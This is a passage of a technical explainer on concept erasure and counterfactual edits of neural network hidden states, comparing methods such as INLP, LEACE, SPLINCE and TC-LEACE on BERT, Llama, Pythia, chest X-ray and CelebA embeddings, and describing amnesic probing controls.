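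They compared the two erasers with four counterfactual methods. AlterRep moves the hidden state across the boundaries of INLP's probes, to the side for the concept's other value. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack use gradients to adjust the hidden state, within a fixed distance, so that a nonlinear probe predicts the other value. The table gives each method's scores at the strength that maximised its reliability.

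| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, rank 8 | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, rank 33 | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

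The discussion in the original 2024 version gives INLP's completeness as 0.35 instead of 0.33. The correct value must be 0.33, because only that gives a reliability of 0.46.

Stronger edits generally increase completeness and reduce selectivity, so reliability improves at first, then levels off or declines. The gradient methods can reach full completeness if they move the hidden state far enough, but their reliability never exceeds 0.55. INLP and RLACE never reach high completeness at any rank up to 40. RLACE's scores fluctuate at high ranks, so its best result, at rank 33, may be partly due to chance.

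The selectivity scores cover only one property, the number of the neighbouring noun. A score of 0.78 means that INLP disturbed this property moderately, but it doesn't measure the effect on tense, word meaning or anything else in the hidden state. Because 81.5% of these nouns in the test set are singular, the probe may also have learned less about their number than its accuracy of 88.4% suggests.

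Canby and colleagues also measured how far each edit lowered BERT's accuracy, and found that more complete and more reliable edits generally lowered it further. The type of edit partly explains this. Turning singular into plural can make BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time, as AlterRep did at most of the strengths tested. Erasing number should leave BERT guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%, or 70% if it always chose the singular, so an eraser cannot lower accuracy as far as AlterRep did without damaging something else. The gradient methods lowered accuracy most at strengths above their most reliable one, where they were much less selective. A larger drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that an edit is better.

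The version published in December 2025 adds GPT-2 and three models from the open Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. It concludes that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones, the reverse of the result in BERT's last layer. The results differ because of layer depth. In BERT, AlterRep outperformed the gradient methods in the later layers, though by less when the validation probes were linear. A likely reason, which Davies and Khakzar describe, is that a classifier's last layer has to make the classes linearly separable for the output component, while earlier layers do not. Scores from the last layer are therefore a poor guide to which method will work best in the middle layers.

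### Why the erasers scored lower

INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, but INLP's reliability was 0.46 and AlterRep's was 0.83. In the original version of their paper, Canby and colleagues took this difference as a sign that removing a concept is inherently less reliable than changing its value. The published abstract does not list this claim among its three main findings, and there are good reasons to doubt the claim.

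The experiment tested only two erasers, neither of which uses a closed-form solution. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way than INLP, so those two methods may not score as low.

The scoring is also stricter for erasers than for counterfactual edits. A probe computes its probabilities from a score that is 0 when both values are equally likely. An eraser has to bring this score to exactly 0 on every input. If it misses by 3 in either direction, the probe gives one value a probability of 0.95, and completeness is about 0.1. A counterfactual edit can aim for a score well past 0, such as 6. If it misses by 3, the probe still gives the new value a probability of at least 0.95, and completeness is at least 0.95.

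More fundamentally, a prediction can be far from uniform without containing any information about the concept. Suppose that after an erasure, the probe gives plural a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05 at random, regardless of the subject. These predictions contain no information about the subject, but each has a completeness of only 0.1.

INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still assigned an average probability of about 0.83 to whichever of the two values it predicted. The score does not measure how often those predictions were correct. If they were usually correct, INLP left much of the concept in place, but if they were correct only half the time, the probe's high probabilities came from other features of the hidden state.

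Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. In the test set, 69.8% of subjects are singular. If a probe gave singular a probability of 0.698 on every input, its predictions would contain no information about any particular subject, but completeness would be only 0.60. Adding a suitable constant vector to all the edited hidden states could move the predicted probability to 0.5 and raise completeness to 1, even though this removes no information.

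### Fixed and refitted probes on the four points

The standard alternative is to train a new probe on the edited hidden states, as INLP does between steps, and compare its performance on held-out data with that of a constant guess. This *refitted probe* measures what information remains after the edit, while a fixed validation probe measures how the edit affects a classifier that is not retrained.

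The four points from the earlier sections show how much these measures can differ. The second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + Z, so a fixed probe can read Z from x₂ − x₁. Suppose this probe assigns probability 0.95 to the correct value on all four unedited points. The concept to preserve is the sign of x₁, which is independent of Z, and a second fixed probe reads it from x₁ with the same confidence. "Distance" in the table is the mean squared distance that the edit moves a point.

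| Edit | Rank | Distance | Refitted probe's best accuracy on Z | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one step | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| INLP, two steps | 2 | 3 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Mean projection | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| LEACE | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One step of INLP removes exactly the direction that the fixed probe uses. The probe then assigns equal probability to every class on every point, so completeness is 1.00 even though INLP left information about the concept in the other direction.

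Mean projection, by contrast, removes the concept completely and preserves x₁ perfectly, but its reliability is 0.18, far below the 0.95 of an edit that left part of the concept behind. Mean projection sets x₂ to 0, so x₂ − x₁ becomes −x₁, which is unrelated to Z. The fixed probe's predictions are as confident as before but correct only half the time.

LEACE does well on both measures, and not only in this example. Its two-class formula, in which β holds the least-squares probe's weights, gives

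β·h′ = β·h − (β·(h − μ) / β·c) β·c = β·μ

The probe's output is therefore the same for every edited state. A validation probe with hidden layers, or one trained on resampled sentences, would not have exactly these weights, so real scores would be lower. LEACE should still have an advantage over orthogonal projections that remove the same direction, such as mean projection. Testing LEACE on the agreement data would show how much of the erasers' poor performance was due to the choice of methods.

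### The case for a uniform target

Canby and colleagues defend the uniform target by distinguishing two uses of erasure. Protecting an attribute such as gender requires assuming that someone will train a new classifier on the edited states. That classifier can learn how common each value is, so the target should be the distribution of the labels. In a causal experiment, the network is frozen and never adapts to the edit. The validation probe is frozen too, because it is meant to measure what the network represents. If the hidden state no longer represents number, they argue, the probe should assign equal probability to singular and plural.

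A causal experiment should include a frozen reader, one that is not retrained after the edit. A refitted probe can recover information that the later layers cannot use, and it does not show whether those layers will misread the edited state. If the later layers read only x₂ − x₁, one step of INLP would completely erase the concept for them. But nobody knows beforehand which directions they read, and a validation probe may use different ones.

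The argument for uniform predictions is weaker. Removing information only requires the predictions to be unrelated to the concept's true value, so each one can still be confident. A network that confidently picks a random verb form is right about half the time, as is one that gives both forms equal probability, so an experiment that measures accuracy would get the same result for both. The difference matters if the experiment measures the probability of the correct verb or lets the model continue writing, because a confident misreading can affect the text that follows.

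Canby and colleagues also suggested why the erasers scored low. The probe learned only from singular and plural subjects, because no natural sentence has its number "nullified". A successful counterfactual edit produces a state similar to those in the training data, but an eraser produces one unlike any of them, and the probe may behave unpredictably on it.

If this explanation is correct, low completeness is partly a measurement failure and is not good evidence that the concept survived. Erasure may still be unreliable as an experimental method, because BERT's later layers were not trained on edited states either. Their behaviour after an erasure may reflect the unusual input as well as the loss of number. This is a reason to include controls in the causal experiment, and a new probe trained on edited states cannot replace them.

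### The framework on newer models

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied these scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and to the much smaller Pythia-70M. They compared only counterfactual methods, so how erasers would score on models of this kind remains an open question. Their own method, HDMI, uses no probe. It shifts the hidden state to raise the score of one verb form and lower that of the other. The table gives their results on the agreement sentences in each model's last layer.

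| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

AlterRep's reliability was 0.83 in BERT, 0.77 in Llama and 0.49 in Pythia. FGSM was unselective in Llama and almost perfectly selective in Pythia, where it also changed the concept less. A method's published score therefore can't replace scoring the edit in the network under study. Some of the variation comes from the probes that guide these edits. Khorasani and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell to about 70% on some tasks in Pythia-70M, which made the edits unstable until they trained the probes on more data.

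They also used CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as *John walked because* and *Jane walked because*. The control concept they chose to preserve was less convincing here. It was the type of the most recent preposition among the last twelve tokens, with "none" as a possible value. In one set, where reflexive pronouns had to agree with a subject followed by a relative clause, all four methods scored a selectivity of exactly 1.00 in both models. But sentences built from one template may contain no preposition at all, or always the same type. A probe can then give the same answer whatever the edit does, so a perfect score doesn't show that the edit preserved the concept. A control concept has to vary within the test data, and its probe has to beat a constant guess before the edit.

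HDMI's high scores also do not make it suitable for every causal question. HDMI selects its edit by the effect on the verb, so a strong enough edit is bound to change the verb. That change cannot show that the model normally relies on the subject's number. Completeness and selectivity measure changes to the hidden state, so they do not reveal this circularity.

### Which measures to report

An erasure experiment should measure completeness mainly with a refitted probe. The probe's cross-entropy loss on held-out data should be reported alongside that of a constant guess, because accuracy alone can miss a concept that is still readable, as it did after the first INLP step. A linear refitted probe tests whether the eraser worked as designed, while a nonlinear one tests for information that later layers might still use.

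The fixed validation probe's accuracy is also worth reporting alongside its completeness score. Suppose completeness is 0.3 and the classes are balanced. If the probe's accuracy is 95%, much of the concept has survived. If its accuracy is 50%, the probe probably doesn't fit the edited states, which a refitted probe can confirm. The probe's average prediction within each class is also useful, because it should be the same for singular and plural subjects.

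Measuring selectivity requires several control concepts, chosen before the edit. The most informative are those that the task depends on and those that correlate with the target, since erasure is most likely to damage these. For each control concept, the experimenter should report probe accuracy before and after the edit, using both the original probe and one refitted on the edited representations. If only the original probe gets worse, the information is still present but encoded differently, and the frozen later layers may also fail to use it. If the refitted probe gets worse too, the edit has probably destroyed some of the information.

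Edit distance and rank require no extra labels, but they are hard to interpret alone. In the four-point example, the edit with the smallest distance was the only one that left the concept readable, and three edits with different results all had rank 1. Distance is useful for comparing edits that are equally complete when measured with a refitted probe. It should be expressed as a share of the hidden states' total variance, because hidden states differ greatly in size between layers and models. Rank is useful mainly for setting up the random-direction control.

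Reliability adds little once both completeness and selectivity are known. A better way to choose the strength of an edit is to plot the two against each other and set a minimum for whichever matters more. An experimenter who expects to report that a concept has no effect should require high completeness, even if this lowers selectivity. Selectivity should take priority when the claim is that the network depends on the concept. The strength should also be chosen on data kept separate from the final evaluation, because the best of forty noisy settings will score better on the sentences used to choose it than on new ones.

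## Keeping other information while erasing a concept

A better projection avoids some of the damage that erasers do to other information, but the rest is unavoidable when that information is correlated with the concept. Many different linear erasers satisfy the condition PC = 0, so one can be chosen to protect a particular label.

### SPLINCE: preserving the covariance with a task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced an eraser called SPLINCE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It protects a label W that the experimenter names in advance, such as a person's profession when the concept Z is gender. Let c be the covariance between the hidden state and Z, and let t be the covariance between the hidden state and W. Among affine erasers, SPLINCE moves the hidden states least on average while meeting two constraints:

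Pc = 0 and Pt = t

The first constraint guarantees linear guardedness. The second keeps every coordinate's covariance with W at its original value.

LEACE usually breaks the second constraint. It uses the least-squares probe β to estimate how strongly Z is present, then subtracts that amount along c. If the probe's output is correlated with W, the subtraction also changes the covariance with W. SPLINCE corrects the probe first. When Z and W each have two values, the general formula reduces to

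γ = β − (β·t / β_W·t) β_W

h′ = h − (γ·(h − μ) / γ·c) c

where β_W holds the least-squares weights for predicting W. The covariance between γ·h and W is γ·t, and the correction makes it zero. Subtracting a quantity that is uncorrelated with W leaves t unchanged.

The two erasers are identical when c and t are orthogonal after whitening, but being orthogonal before whitening is not enough. SPLINCE has no solution if t is a multiple of c. If the two are nearly parallel, γ·c is close to zero and the edit moves the hidden states a long way.

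Holstege and colleagues measured how much covariance other erasers remove, using biographies sampled so that a binary profession label matched gender 90% of the time. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of t, and SAL kept 0.1%. Whether this loss matters depends on what uses the hidden states next.

### Refitted and frozen readers

For a two-valued concept, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all delete the same direction. Let P₁ and P₂ be any two projections with the same null space. P₂ changes h only by adding a vector from that null space, and P₁ deletes any such vector, so

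P₁P₂h = P₁h

A linear reader with weights θ on P₁h therefore gives the same score as one with weights P₁ᵀθ on P₂h. The best linear reader does equally well after either edit, provided the experimenter refits it without a penalty on its weights. With a penalty, the results can differ because the two sets of weights may have different lengths. Holstege and colleagues found that as they reduced the penalty, the differences between erasers disappeared.

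On the four points, LEACE replaces each hidden state with (x₁, x₁), and the orthogonal projection replaces it with (x₁, 0). A refitted reader can recover x₁ from either. But a frozen reader, whose weights cannot change, gets x₁ after LEACE and always 0 after the orthogonal projection if it uses only the second coordinate. The later layers in an amnesic test are also frozen, so two projections with the same null space can give different test results.

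Holstege and colleagues measured profession accuracy on biographies covering 28 professions, both with the original classifier and after retraining it. The original classifier's accuracy was 81.3% before any edit, 78.4% after SAL, and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. With retraining, accuracy was between 81.5% and 81.6% for all three erasers. SPLINCE had no measurable advantage over LEACE here, perhaps because gender and profession are only loosely related across so many professions.

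An independent comparison by Pont and Garth (2026), *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, also found little difference between LEACE and SPLINCE. Their task accuracy on the worst-served group was the same in three datasets and within half a percentage point in the fourth. Training a transformation to separate the task from the concept before erasing improved accuracy much more. On Waterbirds, where the task is to identify the type of bird and the concept is the background, this raised accuracy after LEACE from 13.7% to 74.5%. However, the transformation changes the coordinates that later layers receive, so it suits applications that train a new predictor better than tests of a frozen network.

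SPLINCE had a clearer effect inside the frozen language model Llama 2 7B. Holstege and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The [profession] laughed because" and measured the odds that it would continue with *he* instead of *she*. Each profession had one score for stereotyped gender and another for factual gender (an actress is female by definition), with higher scores meaning more male. They fitted the erasers on 219 professions to remove the stereotype score and protect the factual one, then tested them on 101 others. The table gives the factor by which the odds changed when each score rose by one unit, so a value of 1 means the score had no influence.

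| Eraser | Last 3 layers: stereotype | Last 3 layers: fact | Last 5 layers: stereotype | Last 5 layers: fact | Last 9 layers: stereotype | Last 9 layers: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 1.14 | 4.07 | 0.86 | 5.29 | 1.18 | 6.48 |
| LEACE | 1.04 | 14.30 | 0.63 | 14.35 | 0.90 | 26.12 |
| SPLINCE | 1.00 | 37.94 | 0.64 | 15.09 | 0.87 | 78.17 |

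SAL weakened the influence of both factual gender and stereotypes. LEACE left the influence of factual gender close to its original level when applied to three or five layers. Holstege and colleagues count SPLINCE's higher values as an advantage, but a rise from 15.71 in the unedited model to 78.17 means that the edit amplified this influence. That may be welcome in an application meant to reduce stereotypes. In a causal test it is a side effect, because the edit should change only the concept's influence.

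The second constraint explains how this can happen. In the earlier example with the grammatical number of the subject and the nearest noun, guardedness shrinks the average gap between singular and plural subjects. SPLINCE restores the gap by multiplying the remaining coordinate by 1.56. The frozen readout still gets only about 80% of sentences right, as it does after LEACE, because the multiplication moves no sentence across the cut-off.

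Holstege and colleagues made the exaggeration visible by applying SPLINCE directly to the pixels of face photographs, erasing smiles while protecting the covariance with glasses. The edit darkened the glasses of people who wore them and were not smiling, and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses. Protecting a label with many values was also harder. In a pronoun-resolution task with 40 professions, accuracy fell as SPLINCE edited more layers of Llama 2 7B.

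### The most information that any eraser can keep

Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information any eraser can keep, including nonlinear ones. They measured information in bits. The *entropy* H(h) is the uncertainty about which hidden state will occur, and the *mutual information* I(h′; h) is the amount by which seeing the edited state h′ reduces that uncertainty. Erasure is *perfect* if I(h′; Z) = 0, which means that no reader of any kind can learn anything about the concept from the edited state. Under perfect erasure,

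I(h′; h) ≤ H(h | Z)

where H(h | Z) is the uncertainty about the hidden state that remains once the concept's value is known. To derive the bound, note that the eraser sees only h, so Z adds nothing to what h already says about h′:

I(h′; h) = I(h′; h, Z) = I(h′; Z) + I(h′; h | Z)

The first term on the right is zero under perfect erasure, and the second cannot exceed H(h | Z). An eraser reaches the bound if h′ and Z together are enough to identify h.

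The analysis assumes that there are finitely many possible hidden states, that they outnumber the concept values, and that each state occurs with only one value of the concept. H(h | Z) then equals H(h) − H(Z), so in total bits, perfect erasure need only remove the concept's own entropy. For a two-valued concept with equally common values, that is one bit.

LEACE reaches the bound on the four points. The four equally likely states carry two bits of information, one of which is about Z. LEACE maps them to two equally likely outputs, which carry the other bit and no information about Z.

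Chowdhury and colleagues designed erasers that match hidden states across the concept's values. If the hidden states have the same list of probabilities for each value, the eraser pairs states of equal probability and sends each pair to the same output, which reaches the bound. If the lists differ, the eraser uses a common distribution of outputs and assigns states to outputs partly at random, adding as little randomness as possible. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard, so they used a fast approximation. They also searched for a good output distribution, but one of the original lists often worked better than any the search found.

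An eraser with an extra output can reach the bound when the lists differ, although they concluded that no eraser can. For example, suppose the two values of Z are equally common and each has two hidden states.

| Z | Hidden state | Probability given Z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1/2 | r |
| 0 | B | 1/2 | s or t, equally often |
| 1 | C | 3/4 | r two times in three, otherwise s |
| 1 | D | 1/4 | t |

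For either value of Z, the output is r half the time, s a quarter of the time and t a quarter of the time, so it contains no information about Z. Anyone who knows Z can still work out the hidden state from the output. The edit therefore keeps all 0.91 bits that the bound allows, compared with 0.66 bits for an eraser with only two, equally frequent outputs.

The same construction works for any finite lists, so randomness makes the bound reachable in general. For each value of Z, the states are segments of a line of length 1, and each segment's length equals its state's probability. Cuts go wherever a segment ends for any value of Z, and each resulting piece is an output.

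An eraser that reaches the bound is not necessarily useful, because the theory measures only the amount of information kept. Another edit of the four points sends (1, 2) and (−1, −2) to one output, and (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to the other. Its output also carries no information about Z and keeps one bit, but that bit is the product x₁Z, from which x₁ cannot be recovered.

A label correlated with the concept also faces a stricter limit. The same argument, applied to a label W instead of the whole hidden state, gives

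I(h′; W) ≤ H(W | Z)

If W and Z are both evenly split and agree on 80% of inputs, a state with Z perfectly erased can carry at most 0.72 of W's one bit, whichever eraser is used.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their new erasers on artificial data with three coordinates. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but left the concept readable, while two earlier nonlinear erasers removed the concept along with much of the other information. The new erasers removed the concept completely and reached the bound when the lists of probabilities matched. On text embeddings from OpenAI, the new erasers leaked less information about religion than the other methods and kept about as much information as other nonlinear erasers.

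The method is better suited to shared data than to causal tests. It can pair states that don't resemble each other, so a frozen network may receive a state that belongs to an unrelated input. Erasers constrained to stay near natural hidden states are meant to avoid this problem.

### Erasing a concept overall or within each task label

He and colleagues studied a case where the concept and the protected label are strongly associated. A hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), but does not want to reveal which patients have had a chest tube. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis W is evidence about the tube Z.

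Guessing Z from W alone is called *imputation*. Erasure cannot prevent it when the recipient knows the diagnosis, because it needs no embedding. The embedding adds conditional leakage, which here means information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Let a = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0), as before. The best AUROC that imputation can achieve is ½ + |a|/2. If the embedding adds nothing about Z beyond W, no reader can exceed this ceiling, so an AUROC above it proves conditional leakage. A lower AUROC is inconclusive, because the reader may distinguish patients with the same diagnosis while ranking patients with different diagnoses badly.

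LEACE and SPLINCE provide *global* guardedness, which requires the mean representation over all inputs to be the same for both values of the concept Z. *Task-conditional* guardedness requires these means to match within each value of the task label W. He et al. proved that if W and Z are associated, no representation can have both properties and keep a linear signal for W.

The proof takes a linear score and assumes task-conditional guardedness, so the score's average depends only on W. Call this average g₀ for W = 0 and g₁ for W = 1. Inputs with Z = 1 and inputs with Z = 0 contain different shares of W = 1, so their average scores differ by

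a(g₁ − g₀)

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If a is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score no longer differs on average between the two values of W.

This conflict is between the goals themselves, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. SPLINCE satisfies global guardedness and keeps the linear signal for W, so it must leave linear information about Z within at least one value of W. A similar result holds for nonlinear erasers that make the edited state independent of Z. When a is zero, all three properties can hold together, but global erasure does not guarantee that they do. For example, if W and Z are independent coin flips and the edited state records only whether they differ, the state alone carries no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z.

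The theorem also predicts which inputs become harder to classify. Suppose that a linear score for W is normally distributed with equal spread in every group and separates the diagnoses equally well among patients with and without a tube. Global guardedness then multiplies the separation between the typical groups (sick patients with a tube and healthy patients without one) by 1 − a, and the separation between the atypical groups (sick patients without a tube and healthy patients with one) by 1 + a. If a is 0.77 and the AUROC among patients with the same tube status is 0.9, the AUROC falls to about 0.62 for the typical groups and rises to about 0.99 for the atypical ones. Overall performance gets worse because typical patients are far more numerous.

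### Task-conditional LEACE

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) does not require global guardedness. Let c₀ be the covariance between the hidden state and Z among inputs with W = 0, and c₁ the covariance among inputs with W = 1. TC-LEACE uses the LEACE formula with c₀ and c₁ as the columns of C. The edit removes at most two directions and moves the hidden states as little as possible. Fitting it requires labels for Z and W, but the same matrix applies to every input, so it can edit new inputs without labels.

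In the two-noun example, TC-LEACE deletes only the axis for the nearest noun's number. LEACE does the same when refitted on a balanced sample, but TC-LEACE does it without discarding any sentences. The two methods can differ on real data because balanced LEACE removes the average of the differences within each value of W, whereas TC-LEACE removes each difference separately.

He and colleagues tested LEACE and TC-LEACE on embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without, which puts the imputation ceiling at 0.886. Some of the readers were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small nonlinear networks. The table gives AUROC on patients excluded from fitting.

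| Reader | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, over all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear reader only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Readers could still detect the tube from the LEACE embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis, even though the embeddings would pass two common checks. A linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the best reader over all patients stayed below the ceiling. A check over all patients would also rank TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally once the diagnosis was known.

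LEACE lowered the accuracy of the linear probe for diagnosis, and TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of that loss. The MLP probe lost little accuracy with either method, so LEACE had mostly made the diagnosis harder for a linear probe to predict without destroying the information.

Some of the leakage to linear readers came from estimating the erasers on a finite sample. To separate this from the rest, He and colleagues refitted both erasers on the embeddings to be released. Linear readers given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The theorem predicts the leakage that remained after LEACE.

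They also tested a published method that uses each patient's true tube label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without a tube. EleutherAI's oracle version of LEACE performs the same subtraction for a two-valued concept. After the subtraction, an MLP's AUROC for predicting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. In a second medical network, it rose from 0.803 to 0.946. These results support EleutherAI's warning that the oracle edit can add nonlinear information about the concept.

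The X-rays provide only one pair of labels, and only about 100 patients with a tube but no collapsed lung were available for estimating one of TC-LEACE's two directions in a 768-dimensional space. For a broader test, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as *smiling* and *wearing earrings*. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, erasing one attribute in each pair and protecting the other, using embeddings from four vision networks.

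After LEACE, linear readers predicted the erased attribute on new photographs with an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network, while MLPs scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Among photographs with the same value of the protected attribute, LEACE left at least 91.5% of the original leakage, measured as the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. Most of this leakage is nonlinear, and neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE is designed to remove nonlinear information.

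TC-LEACE helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated. For the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between photographs that differed in the erased attribute. It made almost no difference for the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE for the least associated third. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

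### Choosing an eraser

LEACE is the best default when the experimenter does not know which other information matters, because it makes the smallest average edit that guarantees linear guardedness. SPLINCE and TC-LEACE can protect only a label they are given. After erasure with LEACE, the control concepts used to score selectivity may reveal a label that needs protection.

If the label is known, the next step is to calculate a. The CelebA results suggest that LEACE is enough when a lies between about −0.1 and 0.1. If overlapping directions still make a frozen readout of W worse, SPLINCE is worth trying. Because SPLINCE can amplify W's influence on the network's output, the experimenter should compare that influence before and after the edit. Neither method helps if W and Z share a single direction.

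When the association is stronger, the choice of method depends on the question. TC-LEACE suits a test of whether the network uses the nearest noun's number separately from the subject's. Its completeness has to be measured among inputs with the same W, because a probe retrained on all inputs should still beat a constant guess by inferring the concept from W. LEACE or SPLINCE is the right choice if no linear probe should be able to predict the concept across the whole population, as some fairness or privacy rules might require. A formula from He and colleagues can estimate how much performance a linear task classifier would lose before any edit is made. Its average error on CelebA was about 0.003 in AUROC.

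TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of W and Z. If W has more values, the method needs more data and makes a larger edit, because each value of W can add another direction for a two-valued concept. If a combination never occurs, the experimenter cannot estimate the missing difference and must first collect or construct inputs with that combination. In the noun example, these would be inputs such as "The boy with the keys", where the two nouns differ in number.

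## Running the causal experiment and its controls

Once an eraser has acceptable scores, the experimenter inserts it into the network and measures how the output changes. Almost any edit makes a network somewhat worse, so a drop in accuracy is evidence that the network uses the concept only if it exceeds the drop from comparable edits. Elazar and colleagues proposed two controls for amnesic probing: removing the same number of random directions, and giving the erased labels back to the network. Later experiments kept these controls, but a false claim of causal use can pass both.

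### The procedure

1. Choose the layer and the tokens to edit. Later layers can copy the concept from any token left unedited, so an edit before the last layer should normally cover every token that carries it.
2. Fit the eraser on one set of sentences, and keep separate sets for the validation probes and the final measurement.
3. Apply the eraser at that layer, run the remaining layers unchanged, and compare the output with that of the unedited network.
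4. Repeat step 3, removing the same number of random directions instead.
5. Attach the correct label, called the *gold label*, to each edited hidden state. Retrain the output layer to use it and measure accuracy again.

Elazar and colleagues measured the change in two ways. One was accuracy at naming the right word. The other was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the network's word probabilities before the edit (p) and after it (q):

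D(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the edit changes no probabilities. It can detect effects that accuracy misses, because an edit may shift many probabilities without changing the most probable word.

The random-direction control in step 4 estimates how much accuracy drops when the same number of random directions is removed. The gold-label control in step 5 tests whether the missing label explains the drop caused by the edit. If accuracy stays low even when the network has the label, the edit must have removed something else as well.

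### The original results on BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six grammatical properties from BERT's last hidden states: a word's role in the sentence (its dependency label), its fine-grained part of speech, its coarse part of speech, whether it belongs to a name, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94% of the time before any erasure. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

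| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
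| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Amnesic Probing concludes that BERT's word prediction relies on the first four properties at this point, but not on phrase boundaries. A probe could read phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the size of the drop in word prediction accuracy after erasure.

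A benchmark of 94% is too low for the gold-label figures, because the retrained output layer has extra information. When Elazar and colleagues added labels and retrained without erasing anything, accuracy rose three to four points above the original model's, so full recovery would mean 97% or 98%. For dependency labels, accuracy after erasure fell far short of this even with the gold labels added back, so INLP had removed other information as well.

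They also ran a version in which BERT had to guess a hidden word, as it does in training. Accuracy was 57% before any edit, 33% after INLP removed coarse part of speech, and 55% after random removal. The errors were the kind one would expect from losing part of speech. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*. At 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. This pattern is better evidence than the overall drop, since there is no obvious reason why general damage would turn function words into nouns and verbs.

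Elazar and colleagues warned against reading too much causation into the results. INLP removes only linearly readable information, and its probes may use features that merely correlate with the labels. They therefore treated what INLP removes as an approximation of the property itself. They also declined to rank the properties by importance, because INLP had removed a different amount for each.

### Repeating the test with closed-form erasers

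Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in percent when the input includes the word. The unedited model scores 94.1%.

| Eraser | Dependency: erased | Dependency: random | Fine part of speech: erased | Fine part of speech: random | Coarse part of speech: erased | Coarse part of speech: random |
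|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions harmed BERT's performance more than erasing dependency labels or fine parts of speech, so neither result shows that BERT uses the erased property. The original study found the opposite for fine parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP, which needed more steps in their run.

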